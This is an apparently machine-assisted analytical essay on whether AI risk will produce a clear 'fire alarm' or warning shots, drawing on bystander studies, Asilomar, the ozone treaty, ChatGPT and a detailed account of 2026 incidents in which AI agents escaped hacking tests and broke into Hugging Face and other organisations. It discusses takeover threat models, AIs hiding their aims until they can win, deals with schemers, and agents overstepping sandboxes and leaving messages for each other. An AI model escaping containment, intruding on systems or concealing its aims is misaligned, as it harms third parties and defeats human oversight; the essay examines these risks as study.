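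*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the 2011 analysis by Fischer and colleagues for the claim that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues claimed only that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies overall and absent or reversed in certain ones. It is also unsettled whether danger explains the difference. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* describes camera studies in which bystanders were no more likely to step in when the incident was more dangerous, and in which larger groups that coordinated were better at calming a fight.

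On this evidence, Yudkowsky's premise holds up reasonably well for ambiguous signs of danger but poorly for obvious ones. People near a fist fight can tell what is happening and can see that others have noticed it too. A log file that might show deception is more ambiguous, like the smoke. The camera studies are also about dangers that three or four people can deal with. Bystanders to George Floyd's killing in 2020 pleaded with the police officers and filmed them, but they could not save him because the officers had the power to keep them back.

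### What a real alarm does

Grace tentatively accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, but she doubts that alarms fix this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a vest did. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace says she does not know how well supported that explanation is.

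*Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* gives a better-documented example. A bus stopped in the middle of a tunnel, and artificial smoke surrounded it. The passengers talked about the smoke but stayed in their seats. A siren at 13 seconds alarmed them, but they still didn't get up. Then a recorded voice told people to leave their vehicles and go to the nearest exit. Nine passengers set off at 27 seconds, and the next few got up at 50 seconds.

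Every passenger could hear the siren and knew that the others could too, but this shared knowledge alone did not make them leave. A spoken instruction seems to have had more effect. However, the siren had sounded for only a few seconds before the first people left, and there was no comparison bus without the spoken instruction, so nobody can tell how long passengers would have stayed seated with the siren alone. The passengers also knew that they had come for an evacuation experiment.

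Alarms often work. Proulx (1994), in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, filmed drills in four apartment buildings whose residents knew that a drill was due that week. They started to leave between 30 seconds and more than 24 minutes after the alarm, but most of those who heard it started after about two and a half minutes. Because they expected a drill, they had little reason to fear a fire. They probably left because the written rules required it, so shame about fear adds little to the explanation.

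An alarm also depends on people having learned what it means. Canada's building code requires a particular rhythm of sound, the temporal-three signal, which according to the National Research Council of Canada is meant to tell everyone unequivocally to leave at once. *Study Shows Low Public Recognition of the Temporal-Three Evacuation Signal* (Proulx, 2001) reports that few people recognized it. People who haven't learned the signal lack the shared background that Lewis's account of common knowledge requires.

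Grace also asks what an alarm is supposed to make common knowledge. It cannot be that there is a fire, if there usually isn't one. It might be that there is a small risk, say 1%. People might leave for a 1% risk that everybody accepted but stay for a 5% risk that their friends might think they were imagining. Grace finds this logically possible but unlikely, because hardly anybody knows what risk an alarm indicates. The alarm might instead make it common knowledge that leaving is now respectable. But people know that alarms sometimes fail to make leaving respectable, so someone who hears one cannot be sure that leaving is respectable this time.

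That last argument works well against common knowledge in the strict sense, but less well against the looser kind that groups mostly rely on. An alarm may be enough if it makes each person 90% confident that the others will not laugh, just as one e-mail was enough for the engineer and the operator.

Grace thinks alarms help in several more ordinary ways. They wake people up and alert those who have not seen the smoke. They give a nervous person something to point to besides what she can smell herself. In schools and dormitories, people who stay inside get into trouble, and the noise is unpleasant. Most of these effects come in degrees and don't require everyone to change their minds at once. Many also exist because somebody planned ahead. Neither the dean who writes an evacuation rule in advance nor the students who later obey it look frightened.

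### How a group talks itself into leaving

Without an alarm, Grace expects people to respond roughly as they do when a kitchen smells odd. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says yes, and a third gets up to look. At each step people show a little more concern, and if the others joke about it, they can retreat because they haven't committed themselves. The first person to leave stakes her reputation on there being a fire, which makes leaving less embarrassing for the next person. A few who have left together begin to enjoy one another's company and look down on those still inside.

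This is close to Granovetter's chain of thresholds, and it can stall in the same way. Grace adds the complication that concern can become a sign of belonging to one political side. People on that side then have no reason to play down their fears, while their opponents have a new reason to mock them.

Grace is also not sure that groups are the ones making the mistake. Three people have more information than one, and perhaps a person alone is too jumpy. Groups can panic too. The awkwardness may have little to do with fear. Grace thinks she would find it about as hard to leave a room full of people doing a questionnaire if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. If so, people dislike standing out, which can discourage them from offering reassurance as well as from urging caution. Staff at a company where everyone worries about AI might find it hard to say that a particular model was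 fine.

One reader replied that Grace had mainly proved Yudkowsky's point. The reader wrote that alarms are unsurprisingly rare because they take effort to set up, and that where nobody has made that effort, people have no way to create common knowledge. The reader thought the evidence that people coordinate well before a danger arrives, without any such mechanism, was very thin, and cited as counterexamples the response to COVID-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl accidents, and global warming.

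The demand for evidence is fair, but the list of disasters cannot provide it because it leaves out the disasters that people prevented. Challenger is also an odd example of a missing alarm. On a conference call the night before the 1986 launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in such cold weather. Everyone on the call heard them, but their own managers overruled them.

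Grace concedes in a footnote that she expects the moment for coordinated action on AI to come later than she would like, and suspects it will come too late. But she denies that anything about fire alarms shows this.

### Two cases of acting early

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to object, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973, researchers could join DNA from different species fairly easily, and that summer researchers at a conference voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazards. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California.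 They agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and to avoid a few experiments.

Nobody had fallen ill. The only sign of danger was an argument about what might happen, and some well-known scientists rejected it. Grace briefly cites the case as one where concern spread from a few worried people and met opposition to the end. The case is hard to reconcile with the view that people never act on disputed signs of danger.

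But the letter of July 1974 did much of what Yudkowsky wants from an alarm. The people who might have done the experiments read the same journals and knew that their rivals did too. The letter named the experiments, so readers knew what caution required, and some of those who signed it were giving up work of their own. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. No natural event had raised the alarm, so a small group raised it themselves, without first proving that the danger was real.

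Berg's group was also asking for very little. Few laboratories had the skill to do the work, and most of them relied on a handful of public funders, which could make the advice a condition of a grant, as the American funder did in 1976. The pause delayed some experiments by about seven months, and making laboratories safer then cost money. Genentech, which would commercialize the technique, did not yet exist. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers pointed out that scientists might be liable if someone got hurt, which gave the doubters a reason to accept limits without admitting any fear. Later work suggested that the hazard was much smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the United States loosened its rules within a few years. So the case is evidence that people can act early on a danger, but much weaker evidence that they choose the right dangers.

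The ozone agreement was a larger case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the idea, and two years later the United States banned most CFC sprays. Grace thinks the Academy's report was the closest thing to an alarm in this case, but that it was more like someone smelling smoke, going to look and coming back to tell the others.

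In May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

Governments banned some uses of CFCs in the 1970s, years before anyone had seen the ozone hole. The hole was well suited to serve as an alarm because it was measurable and looked frightening on the maps that newspapers everywhere printed. Yet scientists had not established its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The aircraft measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine came out a few weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later denied that the hole had driven the talks. It probably made some difference to politicians at home, though, and governments moved to a complete phase-out in 1990, once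 the cause was clear.

The negotiators also dealt with the coordination problem. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so a government that ratified early ran little risk of cutting back alone. Members would also stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so free riders would lose customers. A handful of companies made most of the gases. The biggest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply and had announced its support for international limits in 1986, when substitutes were expected.

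The largest player, the United States, also faced little dilemma. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from cancer, even if no other country joined. A government with those figures can act without knowing what others will do. By contrast, each of the two AI companies in the earlier calculation does worse by pausing alone, whatever the level of risk.

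Two successes prove little, especially since they were chosen because they were successes. But they do show that people can act together without an unmistakable public sign. Hiroshima shows that such a sign doesn't always lead people to act together. Grace suggests that 6 August 1945 was a natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously, but that it was unclear what the equivalent of leaving the building when a fire alarm sounds would have been. The United States bombed Nagasaki three days later, and within a few years the Soviet Union had a bomb as well.

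### ChatGPT and the sentence on extinction

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use, on 30 November 2022. About two months later it had an estimated 100 million users. Few technical facts have become common knowledge so quickly. People tried it at work, watched colleagues try it, and read in the newspaper that others were doing the same.

Yudkowsky's forecast has proved partly right. He predicted that sceptics would keep objecting that no AI could write a computer-science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems have since done both, and people still disagree about what follows. But he also expected everyone to stay in roughly the same state of belief until very near the end, and public argument about AI changed more in the six months after ChatGPT's release than in the five years before. This looks like the gradual escalation Grace describes, accelerated by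 one event.

ChatGPT showed everybody that the technology worked, but, like a siren with no agreed meaning, it didn't give people a shared understanding of the danger. Worse, it showed every company that its rivals had noticed the technology too. People did act together, in a sense, but they rushed to pursue it. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and Microsoft put billions more into OpenAI.

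In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model at the time. It collected over 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused. Paul Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had only eleven signatories, but they included people who were giving up experiments they could have started right away. Most of those who signed the 2023 letter had no large model to stop training.

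In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk is much closer to a fire alarm than any new model could be. Grace had written two years earlier that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like an alarm than AlphaGo was, because someone else then takes responsibility for the judgement. After the statement, an official who raised extinction in a meeting could cite the people who built the systems. If embarrassment was holding officials back, the statement should have helped a lot.

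However, the statement committed nobody to anything. It was a single sentence, short enough for so many people to sign, and it left out any remedy on which they disagreed. The company heads who signed it also went on building larger models. To an onlooker, they might have resembled a man who calls out that he smells smoke and then returns to his questionnaire. The people watching him cannot tell whether he thinks leaving alone would achieve nothing or doesn't really believe there is a fire.

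In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The sentence from May might have made that easier, but so might the letter in March, the release of a powerful new OpenAI model the same month, and Hinton's resignation from Google to speak freely about the risks. The governments agreed to study the dangers together and to meet again, but none of them committed to stopping anything.

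## Would failed or clumsy AI attacks come first and be understood?

ChatGPT and the statement on extinction both drew attention to AI, but neither involved an AI attacking anyone. Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming AI event that falls short of catastrophe and leads people to act against a larger danger. An AI would have to misbehave badly while people could still stop it, and people would have to draw the right lesson.

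### Too weak to win, strong enough to frighten

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong which warning shots were most plausible. He imagined an AI about as clever as a very smart politician, which escapes and tries to take over the world but takes over only North Korea before people stop it. He doubted that anything like this would happen. The AI would have to be capable enough to do frightening damage but not capable enough to win, and he thought that range was very narrow. An AI within it would probably know it could not yet win, and wait. He put the chance of one trying anyway at about 5%.

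Kokotajlo counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics, which is a high bar. One reader replied that COVID-19 would probably fail that test as a warning about worse pandemics. The reader expected plenty of smaller AI failures, such as AI employees embezzling money, assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said a series of minor events gradually convincing most sceptics was much more likely than one big event doing so. This is close to the slow escalation Grace describes.

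The same reader thought developers would gradually eliminate the failures they could see, until the only ones left came from patient, treacherous AIs. The earlier incidents would then be a useful warning only if people were willing to generalise far enough from them.

Other readers suggested that even powerful AIs might fail because they were odd. One might destroy its own data centre during the attack because it doesn't understand that it runs on a physical computer. Another might care only about the next hour and so have no reason to wait for better odds.

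### Strong and weak warning shots

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reason to doubt that there will be warning shots in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020). He expects the advanced AIs in use at any time to be very similar, because companies will copy whatever worked for the first one. They would then be about equally aligned or misaligned. Misaligned AIs with the same aims could wait and turn on people together, and none would need to strike early for fear that a rival AI would act first.

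Participants in the discussion under the essay distinguished strong warning shots from weak ones. A strong one is an AI's real but failed attempt to seize power, and a weak one is any lesser misbehaviour. The July 2026 break-ins by AI agents were weak ones. Kokotajlo expected weak warning shots but thought they would make institutions only moderately more careful. A critic of Hubinger's essay thought they could have a much larger effect. The critic also estimated how likely each kind was, assuming that AI abilities grow without a sudden jump and that developers have not solved the problem by the time AIs could do such damage on purpose.

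| Event | Critic's estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to trust | 95% | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug |
| Something comparable to a crime | 90% | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money |
| Major damage and huge news | 60% | An AI secretly plans and carries out the bombing of a building |
| A failed takeover | 20% | An AI releases an engineered pandemic that fails to kill everyone |

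These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that the two sides disagreed more about how people would react than about what would happen. Neither side thought a failed takeover was likely.

Kokotajlo and the critic did disagree about why warnings might be missing. The critic pointed out that people deceive one another long before any of them could take over the world, and saw no reason for AIs to be different unless their abilities jumped suddenly. Kokotajlo answered with the example of a ship's captain who suspects a mutiny. The crew's anger and the number of mutineers may grow smoothly, but sensible mutineers keep quiet until there are enough of them to win, so the captain may get no warning even without a sudden change.

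Mutineers have to find out who else would join them, and a sailor who asks the wrong shipmate warns the captain. AIs as similar to one another as Hubinger expects could skip this risky step.

Kokotajlo also distinguished an AI's ability to take over from its abilities to deceive people and to judge its chances of success. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, the first real attempt will probably succeed, even if every ability improves gradually.

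In 2025 and 2026, several writers argued that AIs might not develop in this order. Models were very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might hide its aims well and still badly misjudge its chances of success. Companies were also retraining or replacing models every few months, and a model that expected its successor to have different aims would have less reason to delay an attack. Both factors make partial failures more likely, though uneven abilities could also make an attack worse. An AI that was very good at biology but poor at politics could kill a great many people without being able to rule the survivors.

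In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant predicts a growing number of narrow AI agents whose small misalignments cause real economic and social damage. Another thinks dangerous misalignment will probably occur and go undetected during the first critical period. If both are right, the accidents people see will come mostly from systems that are not the main danger.

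Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people will catch and correct them, because more strategic systems can anticipate the correction. Warning shots could therefore become rarer as AIs grow more capable, even if developers have not made them safer. Carlsmith would rather see warning shots early, while the evidence can still influence research and policy.

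### An illustration with three generations

Suppose companies build three generations of AI, each of which wants to take over. An attempt by the first generation would have a 1% chance of success, an attempt by the second 10%, and an attempt by the third 60%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If each generation tries as soon as it exists, people see a failed attempt before any successful one unless the first attempt works, so the chance of a warning is 99%. If every AI waits for the third generation, there is only one attempt, which has a 40% chance of failing. The AIs are equally capable in both cases, so the difference comes only from how long they wait.

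A failure works as a warning only if people notice it and trace it to the AI. If they do so 30% of the time, the chance that they recognise the first failure falls from 99% to about 30%. When all the AIs wait, it falls from 40% to 12%. Impatient AIs also give people more than one opportunity to recognise a failure, because if nobody recognises the first, the second generation may fail too.

| Chance that people recognise any given failure | Each generation tries: they recognise the first failure | Each generation tries: they recognise a failure before an AI wins | All wait: they recognise the failure |
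|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 4% |
| 30% | 30% | 54% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 20% |
| 90% | 89% | 97% | 36% |

If nobody ever recognised a failure, the early attempts would raise the chance of a takeover from 60% to about 64%, because the AIs would have three tries instead of one.

It may be hard to trace a failure to an AI. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it concludes that this minimises cost and suffering. One hospital reports a power cut, another blames a software update, and the family of a well-known patient suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has settled on an explanation or lost interest.

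A simulation in another post on the same forum suggests that failed attacks are very likely. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need to have a good chance of winning. The right answer is ten, and their guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after about four years. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after seven or eight years. With three, by a simple calculation, the chance that all of them wait the full ten years is one in eight.

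In a more realistic version, new models arrive over five years and the later ones need less preparation. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, more than seven years too early. The AIs could win if the early models expected to need about a century and were still preparing when a much better model arrived that needed only a year.

The result depends heavily on the AIs making independent mistakes. A thousand AIs copied from three models would behave more like three AIs than like a thousand, so Hubinger's argument about similarity is also an objection to the simulation. An AI that attacks early may also still win, for example if it moves after nine years instead of ten. The simulation is good evidence that varied, overconfident AIs would reveal themselves, but it cannot show whether real AIs would be varied or overconfident.

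An AI with a poor chance of winning might reveal itself without attacking. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes that people pay misaligned AIs to admit their misalignment and cooperate. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one that expected to be replaced might have no better option. In the paper's example, the offer to a first-generation AI would have to be worth more to it than a 1% chance of taking over. A small payment could be enough if the AI wanted something modest, but an AI with unlimited wants could require a very large one. People would also have to decide whether to believe the confession, since an aligned model might falsely confess to get the payment.

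### Why people might draw the wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a clear warning shot may never come, and that people might waste it if it did. They explain why in *The Lemoine Effect* and *Will there be warning shots?*, two essays on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The Lemoine effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The effect begins when the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm about a technology that is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the alarm. When the technology improves, the same alarm is hard to raise again because people have learned to regard the worry as silly.

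The effect is strongest when each sign is only a little worse than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, but only some of the time, in contrived situations, and perhaps while playing a role. A slightly more determined escape attempt is no longer news. They also point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

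Gwern, who wrote the story about Clippy, has argued that people can draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. Because nothing terrible happened, one person concludes that the danger is real and another that it was exaggerated. Whether an event serves as a warning shot therefore depends partly on how people interpret it.

The Lemoine effect is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares state it too strongly when they apply it to all alarms about AI. False alarms do not always stop people from responding. Residents in Proulx's fire drills left their apartments, probably because they had a rule to follow and did not have to decide each time whether the danger was real. The Lemoine effect should be worst where there is no such rule and every alarm's credibility depends on somebody's reputation.

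Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any survivable disaster to come from an AI much weaker than the kind they fear. People may then choose a remedy for the weaker AI. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the real danger was bad people and argue for quickly building an AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies might say a smarter AI would have seen through the trick. Either argument could make sense as a response to terrorism and still speed up the development of superintelligence.

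Even people who correctly blamed the AI might not know what to repair. In January 1967, a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, found that pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse, and redesigned the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares write, when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. This is a strong argument against relying on repairs, but a weaker one against the value of warning shots in general, since people do not need to understand an AI's inner workings to switch it off.

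The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found some direct evidence that a disaster might do little to change sceptics' minds. They brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%, and expected to raise this only to 0.25% if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. But the sceptics may have expected such incidents to provoke a strong response, which would reduce the remaining risk. Their answer doesn't mean they would oppose new laws or predict public indifference.

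### COVID-19, Three Mile Island and Sputnik

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main example of a badly handled shock. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus deadlier or more contagious to study it. COVID-19 then killed millions of people, and researchers still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few scientists do them and the benefits have been negligible. In August 2025, the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide.

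American policy complicates the example, because a few laboratory accidents led to limits on research sooner than a pandemic did. In 2014, government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but within months, in October, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, and the pause lasted until December 2017. After COVID-19, no president ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. That suspension was to last while officials wrote new rules.

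Nobody disputed what had happened in the laboratories in 2014. Critics had also been campaigning since 2011, when two teams of scientists made bird flu spread between ferrets, so they already had a specific request. The origin of COVID-19, by contrast, was ambiguous, and opinions about it soon began to follow party lines. Almost everyone knew about the pandemic, but that did not lead them to agree on its cause.

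The nuclear industry had a weak warning shot eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could have much worse results, but the company did not alert other plants in time. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

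The accident released little radiation, and researchers have not established that it killed anyone. Even so, before the end of the year, American nuclear companies had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of near misses. They knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The accident's effect on orders for new reactors is less clear, because companies had already been cancelling them for several years.

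Three Mile Island is therefore a fairly good precedent for learning from a failure that kills nobody. But investigators could identify the valve, the confusing instruments and the gaps in training, and a reactor does not hide its faults from inspectors. Davis-Besse is the more worrying precedent for AI, because one engineer understood the danger and his warning stalled inside a company.

Sputnik was the most public of the three shocks. When the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957, radio amateurs around the world could hear it. Specialists had expected a satellite, since both superpowers had announced plans to launch one, but many Americans were shocked. Within a year Congress had passed a large education bill and created NASA. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, was about three times its level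 before the launch.

Sputnik is good evidence that a visible event can make a government act on what its specialists already know. But the United States responded by racing the Soviet Union. Many Americans also concluded that their country had fallen behind in long-range missiles, though within a few years it turned out to be well ahead. A failed AI takeover might have a similar effect if governments noticed mainly how powerful the AI had been.

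### Would a shock slow a race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a correctly understood disaster would not slow the race to build artificial general intelligence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first company to deploy a very powerful AI wins 100 if the AI is safe, and deployment costs it 10. Its rival wins nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both companies lose an amount D.

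If the AI has an even chance of being safe, going first is worth 50 − 0.5D − 10 on average, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.5D. Going first is better by 40, whatever the value of D. If a disaster convinced both companies that the worst outcome was far worse than they had thought, they would therefore still choose to go first. A disaster that made the AI look less likely to be safe would change their choice only if it lowered their estimate of that chance below 10%.

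The conclusion follows from the assumption that somebody will deploy the AI. The model compares deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the case where nobody deploys. In the earlier calculation about two evenly matched companies, both could pause, and a clearer danger made a joint pause easier to sustain. Tan attributes the difference to the assumption that a race is already under way, in which holding back no longer deters a rival.

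Tan's remedies include making a company post a large deposit, which it loses if it deploys an AI without a safety certificate, and sharing the winner's prize. If the two companies split the prize equally, neither gains by going first. After a warning shot, governments could impose rules like these even if the companies were not persuaded to stop.

### Does it pay to prepare?

Some people who expect governments to react poorly to arguments about future dangers still hope a shock will make them act. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that moves a problem up the public agenda and briefly makes new laws possible. Officials tend to use that period to pass policies that somebody has already worked out. In 2014, critics of gain-of-function research had a proposal ready, and the experiments were few enough to pause.

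Despite their pessimism, Yudkowsky and Soares accept some of this. They note that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares object to waiting for a disaster before starting work, but that objection is compatible with preparing for one.

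Preparation is worth more when a recognisable failure is more likely. In the illustration with three generations, suppose that people recognise 30% of failures, and that preparation raises the chance of a good response from 20% to 60%. If each generation attacks without waiting, the chance that people recognise a failure and respond well rises from about 11% to 32%. If all the AIs wait, it rises only from about 2% to 7%. Preparation triples the chance in both cases, but the absolute gain is much larger when the AIs don't wait.

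The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions that people could work on before an incident. How would anyone shut down a capable AI that had copied itself elsewhere? Which warnings would matter to which decision makers? Could researchers stage controlled demonstrations that people would find convincing? The agenda also asks how to ensure that the long-term response covers the whole range of risks, so that a cyberattack by an AI is less likely to lead only to better passwords.

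Preparing also creates a risk of false alarms. People who have planned for a crisis have a motive to see one in every odd result, or to stage a demonstration that exaggerates what an AI would do by itself. If they do this often, they will produce the Lemoine effect themselves, and sceptics will be right to discount the next alarm.

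## How did governments and companies respond when AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had spent a weekend inside its computer systems. An AI agent is a system that carries out a long series of steps without a person directing each one. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was running the agent and that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

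Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that staff had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They thought they had sealed the test off from the internet, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

More cases came to light over the next three months, at Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute. All were weak warning shots, because nobody showed that an AI had tried to seize power and the known damage was small. But real people had to respond without knowing how events would turn out, so their behaviour is better evidence than a novel or a game.

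### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intruder. OpenAI had seen earlier signs but had not understood them. Its technical report, published in late August, dates the agents' first failed attempt to get online to 8 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving one another messages. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to a hacking test, and those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of the company's software. Staff took the software offline, repaired the flaws they knew about, and restarted the hacking tests two days later. The managers in charge of such incidents did not yet realise that the messages between agents mattered.

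Agents were on the internet again the next day, and they were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, but nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face. Staff made the connection on 20 July, after the two companies compared their findings. The public learned whose AI it was ten days after the break-in began, and OpenAI took about eight weeks after its first sighting to understand what it had seen.

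OpenAI's July announcement credited the company's own security team with discovering the activity. The team did discover the activity inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and publicly disclosed the intrusion three days before the team's alert. The episode resembles the one at the Davis-Besse reactor, where a warning also stalled inside a company.

The other cases came out mostly because people searched for them after the first. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The two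 victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Irregular also told Meta that one of Meta's models had broken into another company, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. The public learned of the break-in in early August, when a news site published the story and Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026).

The programmer Simon Willison's running list of such cases (Willison, 2026) records that Google learned in July of three break-ins by its Gemini model and told nobody until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google's explanation was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real.

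| Case | When it happened | Who connected it to the developer | When the public learned whose AI it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The two companies together | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review that OpenAI's case prompted | 30 July |
| Meta | Before August | Irregular | Early August, through the press |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | The institute | 5 August |
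| Google, three companies | May | Google, by July | 18 September, through the press |
| OpenAI and RubyGems, a software library | May | Outside researchers | September |
| OpenAI and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia | From May | Wikimedia, after outsiders found agents on other wikis | October |

OpenAI was the first company to admit a break-in, and it had little choice because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. After that an admission was less embarrassing, and Anthropic made one within nine days. Google had much the same kind of thing to admit but did not follow. The sequence looks a little like Granovetter's threshold model of crowds, in which each person acts once enough others have. Reporters and outside researchers uncovered several of the later cases, which is more reassuring about the press than about voluntary disclosure.

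In October, sources told the *New York Times* that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete applications through a visa form on the US State Department's website. The same month, the Australian parliament took up a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that since the breach the company had added monitoring that would let staff immediately stop a training run if a model went online without permission.

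None of these agents was especially stealthy. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, recounts that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder, most of which had failed. If a noisy agent can go unrecognised by its own developer for weeks, writers who imagine a careful one hiding for months don't have to assume that people are unusually inattentive. They still have to assume that the AI is much better at hiding, because Hugging Face found this one within days with its own AI.

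### How good a warning was it?

Newspapers and technology sites covered the July break-in at length, and anyone who worked in AI or computer security could assume that their colleagues had heard about it.

No one knows how much lead time there is, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has offered a guess. In September, he worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but it would not give the agents a decisive advantage. If he was right, between a quarter and a half of that time had passed by early December.

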